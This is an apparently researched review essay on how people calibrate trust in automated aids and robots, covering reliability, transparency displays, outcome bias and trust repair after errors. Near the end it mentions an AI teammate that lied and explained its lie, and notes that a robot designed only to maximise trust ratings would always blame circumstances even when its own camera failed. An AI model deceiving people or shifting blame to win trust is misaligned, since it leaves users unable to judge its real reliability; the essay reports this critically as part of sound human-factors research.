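Decision times fit this account. People with the 90% aid took about three seconds less to make correct decisions, and the difference also appeared on the 90 identical missions. The researchers did not record where anyone looked, so they could not tell whether people skipped the detail or read it without understanding it. They suggest tracking eye movements or hiding the information until someone uncovers it.

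Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose when to open a detailed display. They likewise expect people to open it more often when the aid is less reliable, but they couldn't test this because their aid was always 80% reliable.

Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment had more reason to check the aid's recommendations than most users would. They had to judge the information on every mission, and afterward they learned whether they and the aid had been right. They still accepted about a third of the 90% reliable aid's wrong recommendations. The description "highly reliable" may have contributed by leading them to expect few mistakes from the start.

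### How well people estimate reliability

People can adjust their checking only to how reliable they believe an aid is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) explain in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that people are more likely to accept advice from automation they judge to be reliable.

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Short (2026) asked people to estimate an aid's error rate. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 students, participants used snowfall forecasts to advise a school on whether to close. The forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Each participant saw ten forecasts with weather data and ten without, and learned the actual snowfall after each.

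| Actual error rate | Average estimate, first experiment | Average estimate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 32% |
| 10% | 16% | 18% |

On average, people accurately estimated how often the poorer forecasts were wrong but overestimated how often the better ones were. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people commonly underestimate an aid's reliability, and suggests that they expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. Part of Short's result may have a simpler explanation, which is that an error rate can't be below zero, so when the true rate is 10%, uncertain guesses have more room to be too high than too low.

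People can check a good aid less than a poor one without being overconfident about it. Short's participants overestimated how often the better forecasts were wrong. Overestimating errors should lead people to check an aid more than its accuracy warrants. But the participants still thought the better forecasts were wrong only about half as often as the poorer ones, so a check of the better forecasts would seem only about half as likely to find a mistake.

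An aid's reliability can also fall without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines whether 60 people noticed drops of 5 or 10 percentage points from an initial 75% or 90%. Evidence of such a drop builds slowly. An aid that falls from 90% to 80% will make, on average, four errors in its next 20 recommendations instead of two, and that difference could easily be chance. Outside an experiment, people may not learn the right answer after each decision, so someone who has stopped checking may not see the additional errors.

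### Other experiments that varied both reliability and transparency

Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, 32 people worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. Higher reliability increased trust, correct acceptance and misuse, and people accepted more advice without verifying it. Transparency increased trust and made people's use of the advice more accurate. Its effects did not differ significantly between the two levels of reliability, but with so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

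The swarm researchers also distinguished trust based on reliability, which was associated with fewer correct rejections, from trust based on transparency, which was associated with more. This fits the idea that a good record discourages people from checking, while an explanation gives them something to check.

In the other experiment, reported in Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), people looked out for targets while watching a simulated infantry squad accompanied by a small robot. The robot was right either 67% or 100% of the time. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), it always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and on some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions.

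Trust depended mainly on whether the robot made mistakes. After seeing a mistake, people rated the robot's reliability lower even when it made no more. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they stayed less confident in those ratings for the rest of the trials. The added logic increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither reliability nor transparency affected target detection, workload or situation awareness. Participants only observed the robot and did not decide whether to take its advice, so the experiment cannot show how explanations affect misuse or disuse.

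Short's two experiments differed in whether the weather data could help people identify a bad forecast. In the first, the data always matched the forecast, even when it was wrong, and made decisions less accurate. In the second, the data matched the snowfall that actually occurred, as if the forecaster had misread good data, yet they did not significantly improve accuracy. With the 70% forecasts, people in the second experiment overrode the advice more often, but not selectively enough to gain from it. Short had not told them how to convert the weather symbols into inches of snow, and several found the display confusing.

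### Transparency across many studies

In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results from many experiments. The averages that Short quotes from it appear to be differences measured in standard deviations.

| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
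|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced people's errors less than half as much during automation failures as during routine operation. This resembles the vehicle experiments, where detailed displays mainly helped people accept good advice. The increase in dependence during failures is harder to interpret, because people who follow more wrong advice in a task with two options make more errors, but here errors fell. The averages for dependence and errors may come from different tasks, or some researchers may have counted other behaviour as dependence.

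In a less favourable meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency can mean anything from showing a confidence figure to showing a full calculation, so the average from either meta-analysis may be a poor guide to the effect of a particular display.

### Why trust rose with the scout robot but not here

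With the faulty scout robot, three-sensor reports and confidence statements raised reported trust from 4.3 to above 6 on a seven-point scale. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the detailed display had no significant effect on trust at either level of reliability. The results may differ partly because the two studies compared their explanations with different alternatives.

| Experiment | What people had without the added explanation | Did overall trust rise? |
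|---|---|---|
| Scout robot (2016) | A bare recommendation | Yes with the faulty robot, no with the perfect one |
| Swarm | No transparency | Yes |
| Short, data that matched the forecast | A bare forecast | No |
| Short, data that could reveal errors | A bare forecast | Yes at 70% reliability, hardly at 90% |
| Wright and colleagues, squad robot | Actions, reasons and expected outcomes | Only when it was collecting or filtering information |
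| Gegoff and colleagues, vehicles | Final scores and comparisons | No |

Gegoff and colleagues' medium display already gave people a lot of information, so the high-transparency display had less to add. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled experiments on the same task that compared high transparency with a sparser display, and found that high transparency did raise trust. The increase was small in the one experiment they give details for (*d* = 0.21, *p* = 0.051), so the comparison display can explain why trust rose at all with the scout robot, but probably not why it rose so much.

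Short's results suggest that an explanation's effect also depends on whether it can reveal errors. Compared with a bare forecast, the weather data raised trust at the end of a block of ten only when they could reveal errors, and almost all of that increase occurred at 70% reliability. Likewise, the scout robot's two-sensor reports left trust unchanged, but reports that included the working microphone raised it. In the vehicle task, people could already detect errors from the medium display's totals, although with more effort, and the extra detail did not make them reject more wrong advice.

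Short's evidence for this is only suggestive. The effect of the data on final trust did not differ significantly between the two experiments (*p* = 0.12), and the forecasts with data were different from those without.

Feedback alone cannot explain the difference, because people also learned after entering each building whether the scout robot had been right. But they entered only 24 buildings, not counting repeated searches, whereas the vehicle participants received feedback on 120 missions. The explanations may have mattered less to the vehicle participants because they had a long record on which to base their trust.

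The questionnaires also differed. Gegoff and colleagues used six general statements, such as "I trust the Recommender", while many statements in the scout robot questionnaire concerned particular sensors, some of which worked perfectly. The general scale could detect changes, since it showed a large effect of reliability, and Tatasciore and colleagues found an effect of transparency with a similar scale.

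The timing of the trust ratings may also have mattered. In Short's first experiment, the weather data raised trust when people rated each forecast but not when they rated the forecaster at the end. The scout robot's partners rated it after each eight-building mission, while participants in the vehicle study gave a single rating after all 120 missions.

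## Why reported trust can rise when ability does not

The scout robots in Wang and colleagues' study of military cadets were equally accurate whether or not they stated their confidence. Yet the cadets' average trust rating was 5.07 out of 7 for robots that stated their confidence and 2.99 for robots that explained nothing. The confidence statements may have made the robots more useful and so more deserving of trust. But people may also trust a robot more because they credit it with their own good results, wrongly believe they understand it, or are persuaded by an explanation regardless of its content.

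### A more useful robot

Confidence statements made the robots more useful without making them more accurate, because they helped the cadets tell the robots' correct judgments from their wrong ones. Wang and colleagues think the cadets gave the silent robots low ratings because following them had led to mistakes.

Some of the rise in reported trust can be justified even when the robot's ability hasn't changed, because the questionnaire covers more than accuracy. The version that Gurney and colleagues list for the 2016 experiment includes items on whether the robot "is aware of its own limitations" and whether it has capabilities that can improve the team's performance. A faulty robot that signals which of its judgments are doubtful deserves higher scores on both items than one that doesn't, but not on the items about the accuracy of its camera, which is just as broken. Separate scores for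 these items would help show how much of the rise was justified, but the researchers reported only averages.

The cadets got better with practice at using the robots' confidence statements to avoid mistakes, but their trust ratings hardly rose. If usefulness explains their trust, the ratings should have risen too. After the first mission, the average rating was 5.00 for robots that stated their confidence and 2.91 for the others. That gap of 2.09 points was almost the same as the average over all eight missions, 2.08. The cadets may have seen at once that the statements could help them, before they had learned to use them well, but their ratings don't seem to have followed their results closely.

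Usefulness is even less likely to explain a rise in trust when decisions do not improve. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 online participants steered a ship and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship and was right 87% of the time. Half of the participants also read the aid's reason, for example that a ship had been shadowing theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves.

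These reasons raised reported trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 (*d* = 0.37). They did not significantly change accuracy, which averaged 75% across both groups when the aid was on. When the aid was wrong, people who saw its reasons followed it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the others (*p* = 0.39). Each person saw only about two wrong recommendations, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment found no sign that the reasons helped people reject wrong advice, but it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

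Participants seemed to read the reasons, taking 2.3 seconds over the move on which a reason first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the move before. They could also have used the counts as a rough measure of confidence, since 13 matching moves out of 15 are better evidence than nine. They could make up to 35 moves before answering, but those given reasons did not make significantly more moves than those without. Patton and colleagues suggest that people could already recognise hostile behaviour once the aid had pointed out a ship, or that keeping track of all the ships left them too little attention to use the reasons.

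### Credit for one's own success

People may also judge a robot by how well things turned out for them, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Gurney and colleagues give the example of two equally able students who get the same advice from a fallible literature-search program. One happens to follow the good advice and ignore the bad, gets a better grade, and will probably rate the program higher as a result.

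They looked for this bias in the 2016 experiment and in a later one, in which people searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned from its mistakes. In both, people with the same version of the robot received the same advice. Gurney and colleagues fitted this model to the ratings:

rating = *β*₀ + *β*_C × *C* + *β*_F × *F* + effect of the robot's version + error

Here *C* is the person's share of correct decisions and *F* is their compliance. Among people with equal compliance, those with a higher *C* rejected more of the robot's wrong advice and less of its correct advice. The coefficient *β*_C is the predicted difference in rating, on the seven-point scale, between a person who gets every decision right and one who gets every decision wrong.

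| Quality rated | *β*_C, 2016 experiment | *β*_C, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.12 (not significant) | 3.03 |
| Benevolence | 3.02 | 4.52 |
| Integrity | 1.91 | −0.71 (not significant) |

People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning they were more inclined to say it cared about their welfare. Each additional correct decision went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (3.02 ÷ 24) and 0.10 points higher in the second (4.52 ÷ 45).

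The evidence is weaker for ability, the only quality included in Wang and colleagues' trust scores. Only 78 people in the 2016 data had complete ability ratings, and the coefficient's standard error was 1.45. Its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −2.8 and 3.0, so the result neither supports the bias nor rules it out. The coefficient was significant in the later experiment, but adding *C* and *F* to the model did not significantly improve its fit (*p* = 0.08), and Gurney and colleagues call this weak support.

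Even if the later coefficient is right, outcome bias would explain only part of the rise in trust. The cadets' share of correct decisions rose by 16 percentage points, which predicts a rise in trust of 0.16 × 3.03, or about 0.5 points, out of the actual 2.1. For the faulty robot in 2016, the same calculation gives 0.6 points out of 1.8. Including the model's coefficient for compliance (−2.88) changes the predicted rise to about 0.8 points for the cadets and 0.3 for the 2016 robot. The calculation is rough because it uses differences between people who had the same robot to predict differences between robots.

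Bias may not fully explain why people who made good decisions also rated the robot highly. Those who understood its explanations better may have found it more useful, which would justify rating its ability higher, though not its benevolence. People who liked the robot may also have paid more attention to its reports and so made better decisions.

Gurney and colleagues compare their result to the fundamental attribution error, in which people put too much weight on someone's character and too little on the situation. They suggest that participants' moods may have affected their ratings, or that people found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. To test whether mood matters, they propose an experiment in which everyone achieves similar results but some people are put in a better mood than others.

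### A feeling of understanding

When the robot gave confidence statements, the cadets felt they understood it better but were worse at naming its faulty parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets with a silent robot had to work out what was wrong with it, while those who heard a confidence figure could act on the figure without wondering where it came from.

The cadets' lower scores don't mean they understood the robot less well in every way. A person can use a percentage to judge which calls to doubt, but the test did not measure that. The scoring is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the robot as having one faulty sensor, but their account of the test lists the faulty parts as the "audio/video processing units", so a cadet who named only the camera may or may not have received credit.

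A feeling of understanding probably doesn't explain most of the rise in trust. Perceived understanding rose by 0.9 points, less than half as much as trust, and stayed below the middle of the scale. The cadets therefore gave fairly high trust ratings to robots they did not feel they understood well. The two-sensor reports in the earlier experiment also suggest this, since they increased perceived understanding in the pilot analysis but did not raise trust in the 2016 results.

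### Excuses and social signals

An explanation can also make a teammate's mistakes seem more excusable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to search slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

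Such an explanation can correct an overreaction to a few errors if the aid is reliable. But when the aid is poor, the explanation encourages people to follow bad advice, unless it also helps them recognise the slides where the aid is likely to fail.

An explanation may work just because it sounds like a reason. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues put online participants in a simulated office, where a robot led them to a meeting room by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed to one exit while a crowd ran toward another. The robot used one of four messages to invite each participant to follow it.

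| Reason in the robot's message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation without a reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The first two messages gave people no useful information, and the increases from 12% to 22% and 25% were not statistically significant. The group that received no message also came from an earlier experiment. Nayyar and colleagues therefore leave the effect of uninformative messages to future work.

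The difference between the bare invitation (22%) and the message about the closest exit (44%) is better evidence, because the researchers tested both in the same experiment and the difference was significant. Both exits were equally far away, so the message gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit. The experiment measured whether people followed the robot, not how much they reported trusting it, so it shows only that a claim people have to take on faith can change their behaviour.

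A robot can also gain trust without explaining anything. In Manor, Cohen and colleagues' (2025) *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, 80 students each took turns with a robotic dog, controlled by a hidden researcher, to search for cubes that would help decipher a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either ignored the student's searches or followed along, hopping about when the student succeeded and lowering its head when they didn't.

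When the robot dog searched badly, students trusted it much more if it was attentive (*p* < 0.001). Trust in the attentive but incompetent dog did not differ significantly from trust in a competent one. The trust questions concerned cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its task accurately. Yet when students rated competence directly, the competent dogs scored higher, at 7.0 against 5.5 out of 9. In interviews, some students with an attentive but incompetent dog compared its mistakes to their own.

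Attentiveness may also have increased misuse. After the search, the dog recommended answers to nine reasoning puzzles, and five were wrong. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog chose its wrong answers more often, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Some students may have reached the same wrong answers on their own, but random assignment should have made this about equally common in each group.

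The robots' appearance also affected trust initially. After the first mission, the cadets trusted robots that looked like dogs less than robots that looked like machines (3.58 against 4.39). The difference was no longer significant from the second mission on, but the effect of confidence statements lasted through all eight. The two-sensor reports in the 2016 experiment did not raise trust, as they should have if any added message made the scout robot seem more cooperative and so more trustworthy. A social signal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it may have contributed.

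### The weak link between trust and reliance

Studies of automation have generally found only a weak connection between trust and behaviour, so a rise in reported trust may not change what people do very much. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they followed or used an automated system. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Some studies had as few as six participants, but weighting each correlation by its sample size gives about 0.17, so small samples don't explain the low average.

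*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) likewise reports a low average correlation. In the experiments it reviewed that varied an aid's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

Trust and behaviour can also respond to different things. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge, with the help of an automated aid, whether pictures contained more blue or more orange. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's willingness to switch to the aid's answer moved in the same direction as its accuracy, but their trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Neither group's trend in switching was significant by itself, so the evidence for the change in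 behaviour comes from the contrast between the groups.

More recent studies of AI advice vary in how strongly they link trust to reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's advice, so trust accounts for about 18% of the differences between people in following it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in a conversational AI's competence predicted reliance on it, and only modestly (standardised coefficient 0.21). Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because social barriers made it harder to approach an expert.

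Raising someone's trust may change their behaviour even if trust and behaviour are only weakly correlated across people. One person may trust an aid more than another does but follow it less, because they are also more confident in their own judgement. Correlations between trust and compliance are especially hard to interpret, because a person who has good reason to trust a robot may follow it less often. The cadets' trust rose by two points, but their compliance fell by ten percentage points, mostly because they had stopped following the robot's mistakes.

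### Measuring warranted trust

A single trust rating at the end of a task can't separate these possible reasons for higher trust, and it may also reflect things that have little to do with the teammate's advice. Gegoff and colleagues found that people's trust in the vehicle aid correlated strongly with how usable they thought it was. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

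Researchers could test whether extra trust is warranted by varying how informative an explanation is while keeping the teammate's accuracy the same. One group of cadets might hear no confidence statements, a second the robot's real confidence figures for each building, and a third the same figures shuffled between buildings. If average trust were 3 without statements, 5 with the real figures and 4 with the shuffled ones, half of the rise would have come from hearing any number and the rest from the information in it.

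Ratings for each recommendation would be even more informative if people gave them before learning whether the robot was right. That outcome could not then influence the rating, and researchers could compare trust in right and wrong calls. If people gave right calls an average of 6 and wrong ones an average of 3, their trust would be related to whether the robot was right. If they gave both a 5, the explanation would have increased trust in the robot without making its mistakes easier to spot. A test of understanding could also ask people to predict which calls will be wrong, in addition to which part is broken.

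Researchers still need logs of what people did with right and wrong advice, because people's own accounts of their behaviour can be inaccurate. In the evacuation experiment, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but on average only about 31% ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started to follow the robot and then changed their minds.

Eye tracking can add to these logs. In the few studies that Patton found, people who trusted automation more looked at it less (an average correlation of −0.31). But someone who looks less may have learned when checking is unnecessary or may have become careless, so researchers still need to know whether they catch the errors.

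Judging by their behaviour, at least some of the cadets' additional trust was warranted, since they went from following nearly all of the robot's wrong advice to following about a third of it. The people searching for hostile ships also reported more trust, but showed no detectable improvement of this kind. The ratings alone can't show whether 5.07 was too much trust in the scout robot or 2.99 too little, because a seven-point scale has no correct value for a robot that is right 80% of the time and signals its mistakes.

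## Explanations, apologies and promises after an error

The scout robot gave its reasons before each decision, so its explanations could keep trust from falling but had little chance to restore it. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, distinguish four ways a robot can try to repair trust after a mistake. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame and often shifts it elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the mistake, and a promise says the robot will do better in future.

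### How much trust should come back

If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the average trust ratings before the error, after it and after the repair, the share of the lost trust that came back is

recovered share = (*T*₃ − *T*₂) ÷ (*T*₁ − *T*₂)

A comparison group with no trust repair shows how much trust would have recovered anyway, but only if the groups had about the same trust at *T*₂. If one group's ratings fall unusually far by chance, they will tend to rise again, an effect called regression to the mean.

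Trust shouldn't always recover fully after an error. Suppose a person has seen a robot get 19 of 20 calls right and so expects it to be right 95% of the time. After one more mistake, its record is 19 out of 21, or about 90%, and it would need 19 correct calls in a row to get back to 95%. The person's trust should return as soon as the robot apologises only if they have some reason not to count the mistake. An explanation can provide one if the cause was rare, has been fixed, or is something the person can recognise next time.

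### One error, followed by regret or an explanation

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), 66 people, mostly students, walked back to a base camp in a shooter game while an artificial teammate warned them about enemies. It first advised them, correctly, to take shelter. It then told them to move forward because it had detected nobody, but an enemy appeared.

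A little later, the teammate admitted that its advice had been wrong. One group of participants also heard an explanation, that the teammate had made a classification error because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon. A second group heard that the teammate was really sorry, and a third heard both the explanation and the regret. The comparison group heard only the admission.

Trust averaged 5.06 out of 7 before the error, 4.01 after it and 4.44 after the message, so about 41% of the lost trust came back. The rise after the message was significant in some groups but not in others.

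| What the teammate added to its admission | Participants | *p*-value for the rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.199 |
| An explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Regret and an explanation | 18 | Below 0.001 |

Kox and colleagues concluded that regret was crucial and that an explanation helped only alongside it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The group that later heard both regret and an explanation had already lost more trust than the groups that heard only one of them (*p* = 0.010 and 0.007), although the game had been identical for everyone until then. Its larger recovery may therefore be partly regression to the mean. It also ended with less trust than the group that heard only the admission, and no two groups differed significantly at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that an apology leaves people more trusting than a plain admission.

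Messages of regret or explanation made no detectable difference to whether people meant to take the teammate's advice. Participants rated how likely they were to follow each recommendation. Across all messages, the average fell from 5.85 for the first call to take shelter to 4.43 for the same call after the error. (The researchers describe a six-point scale but report an average of 6.09, so the scale must have been longer.) The later call was correct, so the error had made people less willing to follow good advice.

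When the researchers talked to participants afterward, some said that the explanation had reassured them. Others had become suspicious because it suggested that the system was working near the limit of its abilities. Both reactions make sense, because the explanation didn't include how many enemies carry an ally's weapon. If few do, the error was a rare event, but if many do, it will happen again. Participants couldn't check an unseen enemy's weapon for themselves.

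Kox and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that a robot's apology worked only if the robot gave it when people next had to decide whether to trust it, not straight after the error. They take their own result as evidence against this, but it is weak evidence either way because their groups already differed before the apology.

### A mistake or a choice

An explanation can also reveal that the harm resulted from a deliberate choice. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students each followed a virtual partner through two areas with hidden explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. In both missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. After one explosion, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, the partner said it had knowingly put the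 student in danger by taking the quickest route because the team was losing time.

Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on each of the three qualities in Mayer's model. The averages combine ratings of the robot and the soldier because both followed the same pattern.

| | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak sensor** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
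| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting level, but its ability rating recovered only a little over a third of what it had lost. When the partner said it had made a choice, its benevolence rating fell further. Every student heard an explanation in both missions, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. But that can't account for the gap in final benevolence ratings, which were 3.8 after the sensor explanation and 2.7 after the choice explanation, because the same students gave both ratings.

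The rise in perceived ability after the sensor explanation is odd, because a sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting the failure made the partner seem self-aware, or that students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Some students did distinguish between the sensor and the partner in their written answers, even when the partner was a robot. But that distinction doesn't help someone decide whether to follow the robot's next instruction, since a robot with a bad sensor gives bad directions even if its reasoning is sound.

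By contrast, the fall in perceived benevolence after the other explanation looks like good calibration, because the students had just learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time.

Other experiments also suggest that an explanation's effect depends on what it reveals. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, ran an online experiment with 156 people. Trust in an AI teammate increased when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but decreased when it explained why it had lied. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared a robot's use of an apology, a denial and compensation. Denial made people the most uncomfortable, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or a lack of integrity.

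Bai and Chen had a robot depart from a person's directions in a navigation task and then explain why. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A designer who cared only about trust ratings would therefore have the robot always blame circumstances, even when its own camera was at fault.

### When the robot had a good reason

A robot can also lose people's trust without making a mistake, if it does something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, showed 82 people the route a robot would take to a supply drop. The robot kept to the route in a training mission. In the next mission it left the route, because the river ahead had dried up and the team could cross there instead of going round by the bridge. The robot gave this reason to half of the participants as it turned, and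 said nothing to the other half.

Trust stayed level when the robot explained why it turned and fell when it didn't. The difference was 1.2 points out of 7 just after the turn and 0.8 at the end of the mission. The explanation prevented a loss of trust rather than repairing one. The explaining robot also gave regular updates, while the other never spoke, so its voice alone might have made it seem more trustworthy. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the updates made no difference to trust in the training mission, when the robot did what people expected.

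At the end, half of each group read that they had arrived two minutes early, and the other half read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. Trust differed by 1.6 points between the two endings, twice the remaining effect of the explanation. People who had lost trust in the silent robot regained much of it when the shortcut worked.

In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was wrong, because the river had not fully dried up. The researchers found no sign that explaining raised trust any less in these missions than in the successful ones. If participants still trusted the robot more because of an explanation that had proved false, that extra trust was unwarranted. Participants had to follow the robot throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust would have led them to choose to follow it into the quicksand.

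The clearest case of trust returning to its starting level comes from a firefighting game. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people put out fires, some of which required a robot's help. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and explained to the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

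| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The final ratings differed significantly (*p* = 0.026). About half of the lost trust returned without an explanation as the robot resumed helping, and the explanation accounts for most of the rest. The first drop was similar in both groups, so the explanation didn't soften it. In the supply mission, the explanation did prevent a drop, perhaps because the detour did people no immediate harm, while the firefighters needed help and didn't get it.

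Two things make the recovery less impressive. "I'm busy" is curt enough to annoy people, so a politer refusal without a reason might have done nearly as well. Webb and colleagues also gave a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and average scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. Only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so there is little evidence that the explanation helped overall trust. It may have helped some aspects of trust, since ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose with the explanation and fell without it.

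The robot in this game was also right to refuse, and the players could see that once they learned a fact they had been missing. If a robot sends someone into a building with gunmen inside because its camera doesn't work, the true explanation can't show that it behaved well.

### Repeated errors

A faulty robot is also likely to fail more than once. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. The experiment had 240 participants, according to a news report by Innovation Toronto. None of the four strategies restored trust to its original level. In a University of Michigan news release, Robert concluded that trust can't be fully restored after three violations and three attempts at repair.

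Webb and colleagues point out that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. The robot's record also recovers slowly. If the robot with 19 right calls out of 20 makes three more mistakes, its record drops to 83%, and it needs 57 correct calls in a row to return to 95%. A robot's promise to do better may also be less convincing if it has already made one and then repeated the same mistake.

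Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain trust. But a robot that has improved may never get to show that it has, because people may already be working around the robot.

### Promises without improvement

Wang and colleagues tested a promise in their experiment with military cadets, in which each robot misjudged three of 15 buildings. After each mistake was revealed, half of the robots acknowledged which building they had got wrong and promised to update their algorithms when the team returned to base.

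The acknowledgements had no significant overall effect on trust, compliance, correct decisions or understanding. Their effect on trust may have depended on whether the robot also stated its confidence, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.054).

| Reported trust (1 to 7) | No explanation | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement | 2.86 | 5.09 |
| Acknowledgement and promise | 3.13 | 5.05 |

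Even without confidence statements, the gain was only 0.27 points, about an eighth of what confidence statements added. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations alone may have been enough, since a robot that had said it was only 63% sure had, in a way, already admitted that it might be wrong.

The cadets also had no chance to see the promise kept, because each robot was to update itself after the mission and the cadets worked with a new robot in the next one. Even a cadet who believed the promise had no reason to expect better advice at the next door. The cadets rated their trust only once per mission, after all three mistakes, so the 0.27 points could reflect either trust they had regained or trust they had never lost.

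### Robots that do change

Wang and colleagues proposed a robot that would learn during the mission. Its model would include the possibility that a sensor had failed, and each time the person found gunmen that the camera had missed, the robot would trust its camera less. The invented sensors from the earlier example show how this could work. A working camera misses 30% of gunmen and a broken one misses them all. If the robot starts with a 5% suspicion that its camera is broken, then after *n* misses

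probability that the camera is broken = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Gunmen missed so far | Probability that the camera is broken | Belief that the next building is safe, if only the microphone raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 57% |
| 1 | 15% | 53% |
| 2 | 37% | 46% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |

After two misses, the robot would rate danger as more likely than safety and warn the person, so it could avoid a third miss. When explaining its error, it could also tell the person that it now gives its camera less weight.

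Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, built a robot that did learn, though by a different method. It had no model of its sensors' error rates, but learned from results which recommendation to give for which readings as people searched 45 buildings with it. It explained itself using a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. The path through the tree gave the reason for each recommendation, and changes in the tree after a result showed what the robot had learned.

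One group heard only the robot's recommendations, a second also heard the reasons, and a third heard the reasons and what the robot had learned. Gurney and colleagues quote an example of the third kind, in which the robot says that it misjudged an unemployment office and has updated its model, but would still give the same recommendation for the same readings. This is more useful than a promise because a person who also hears the readings at each door can recognise the combination that led to the error and overrule the robot next time.

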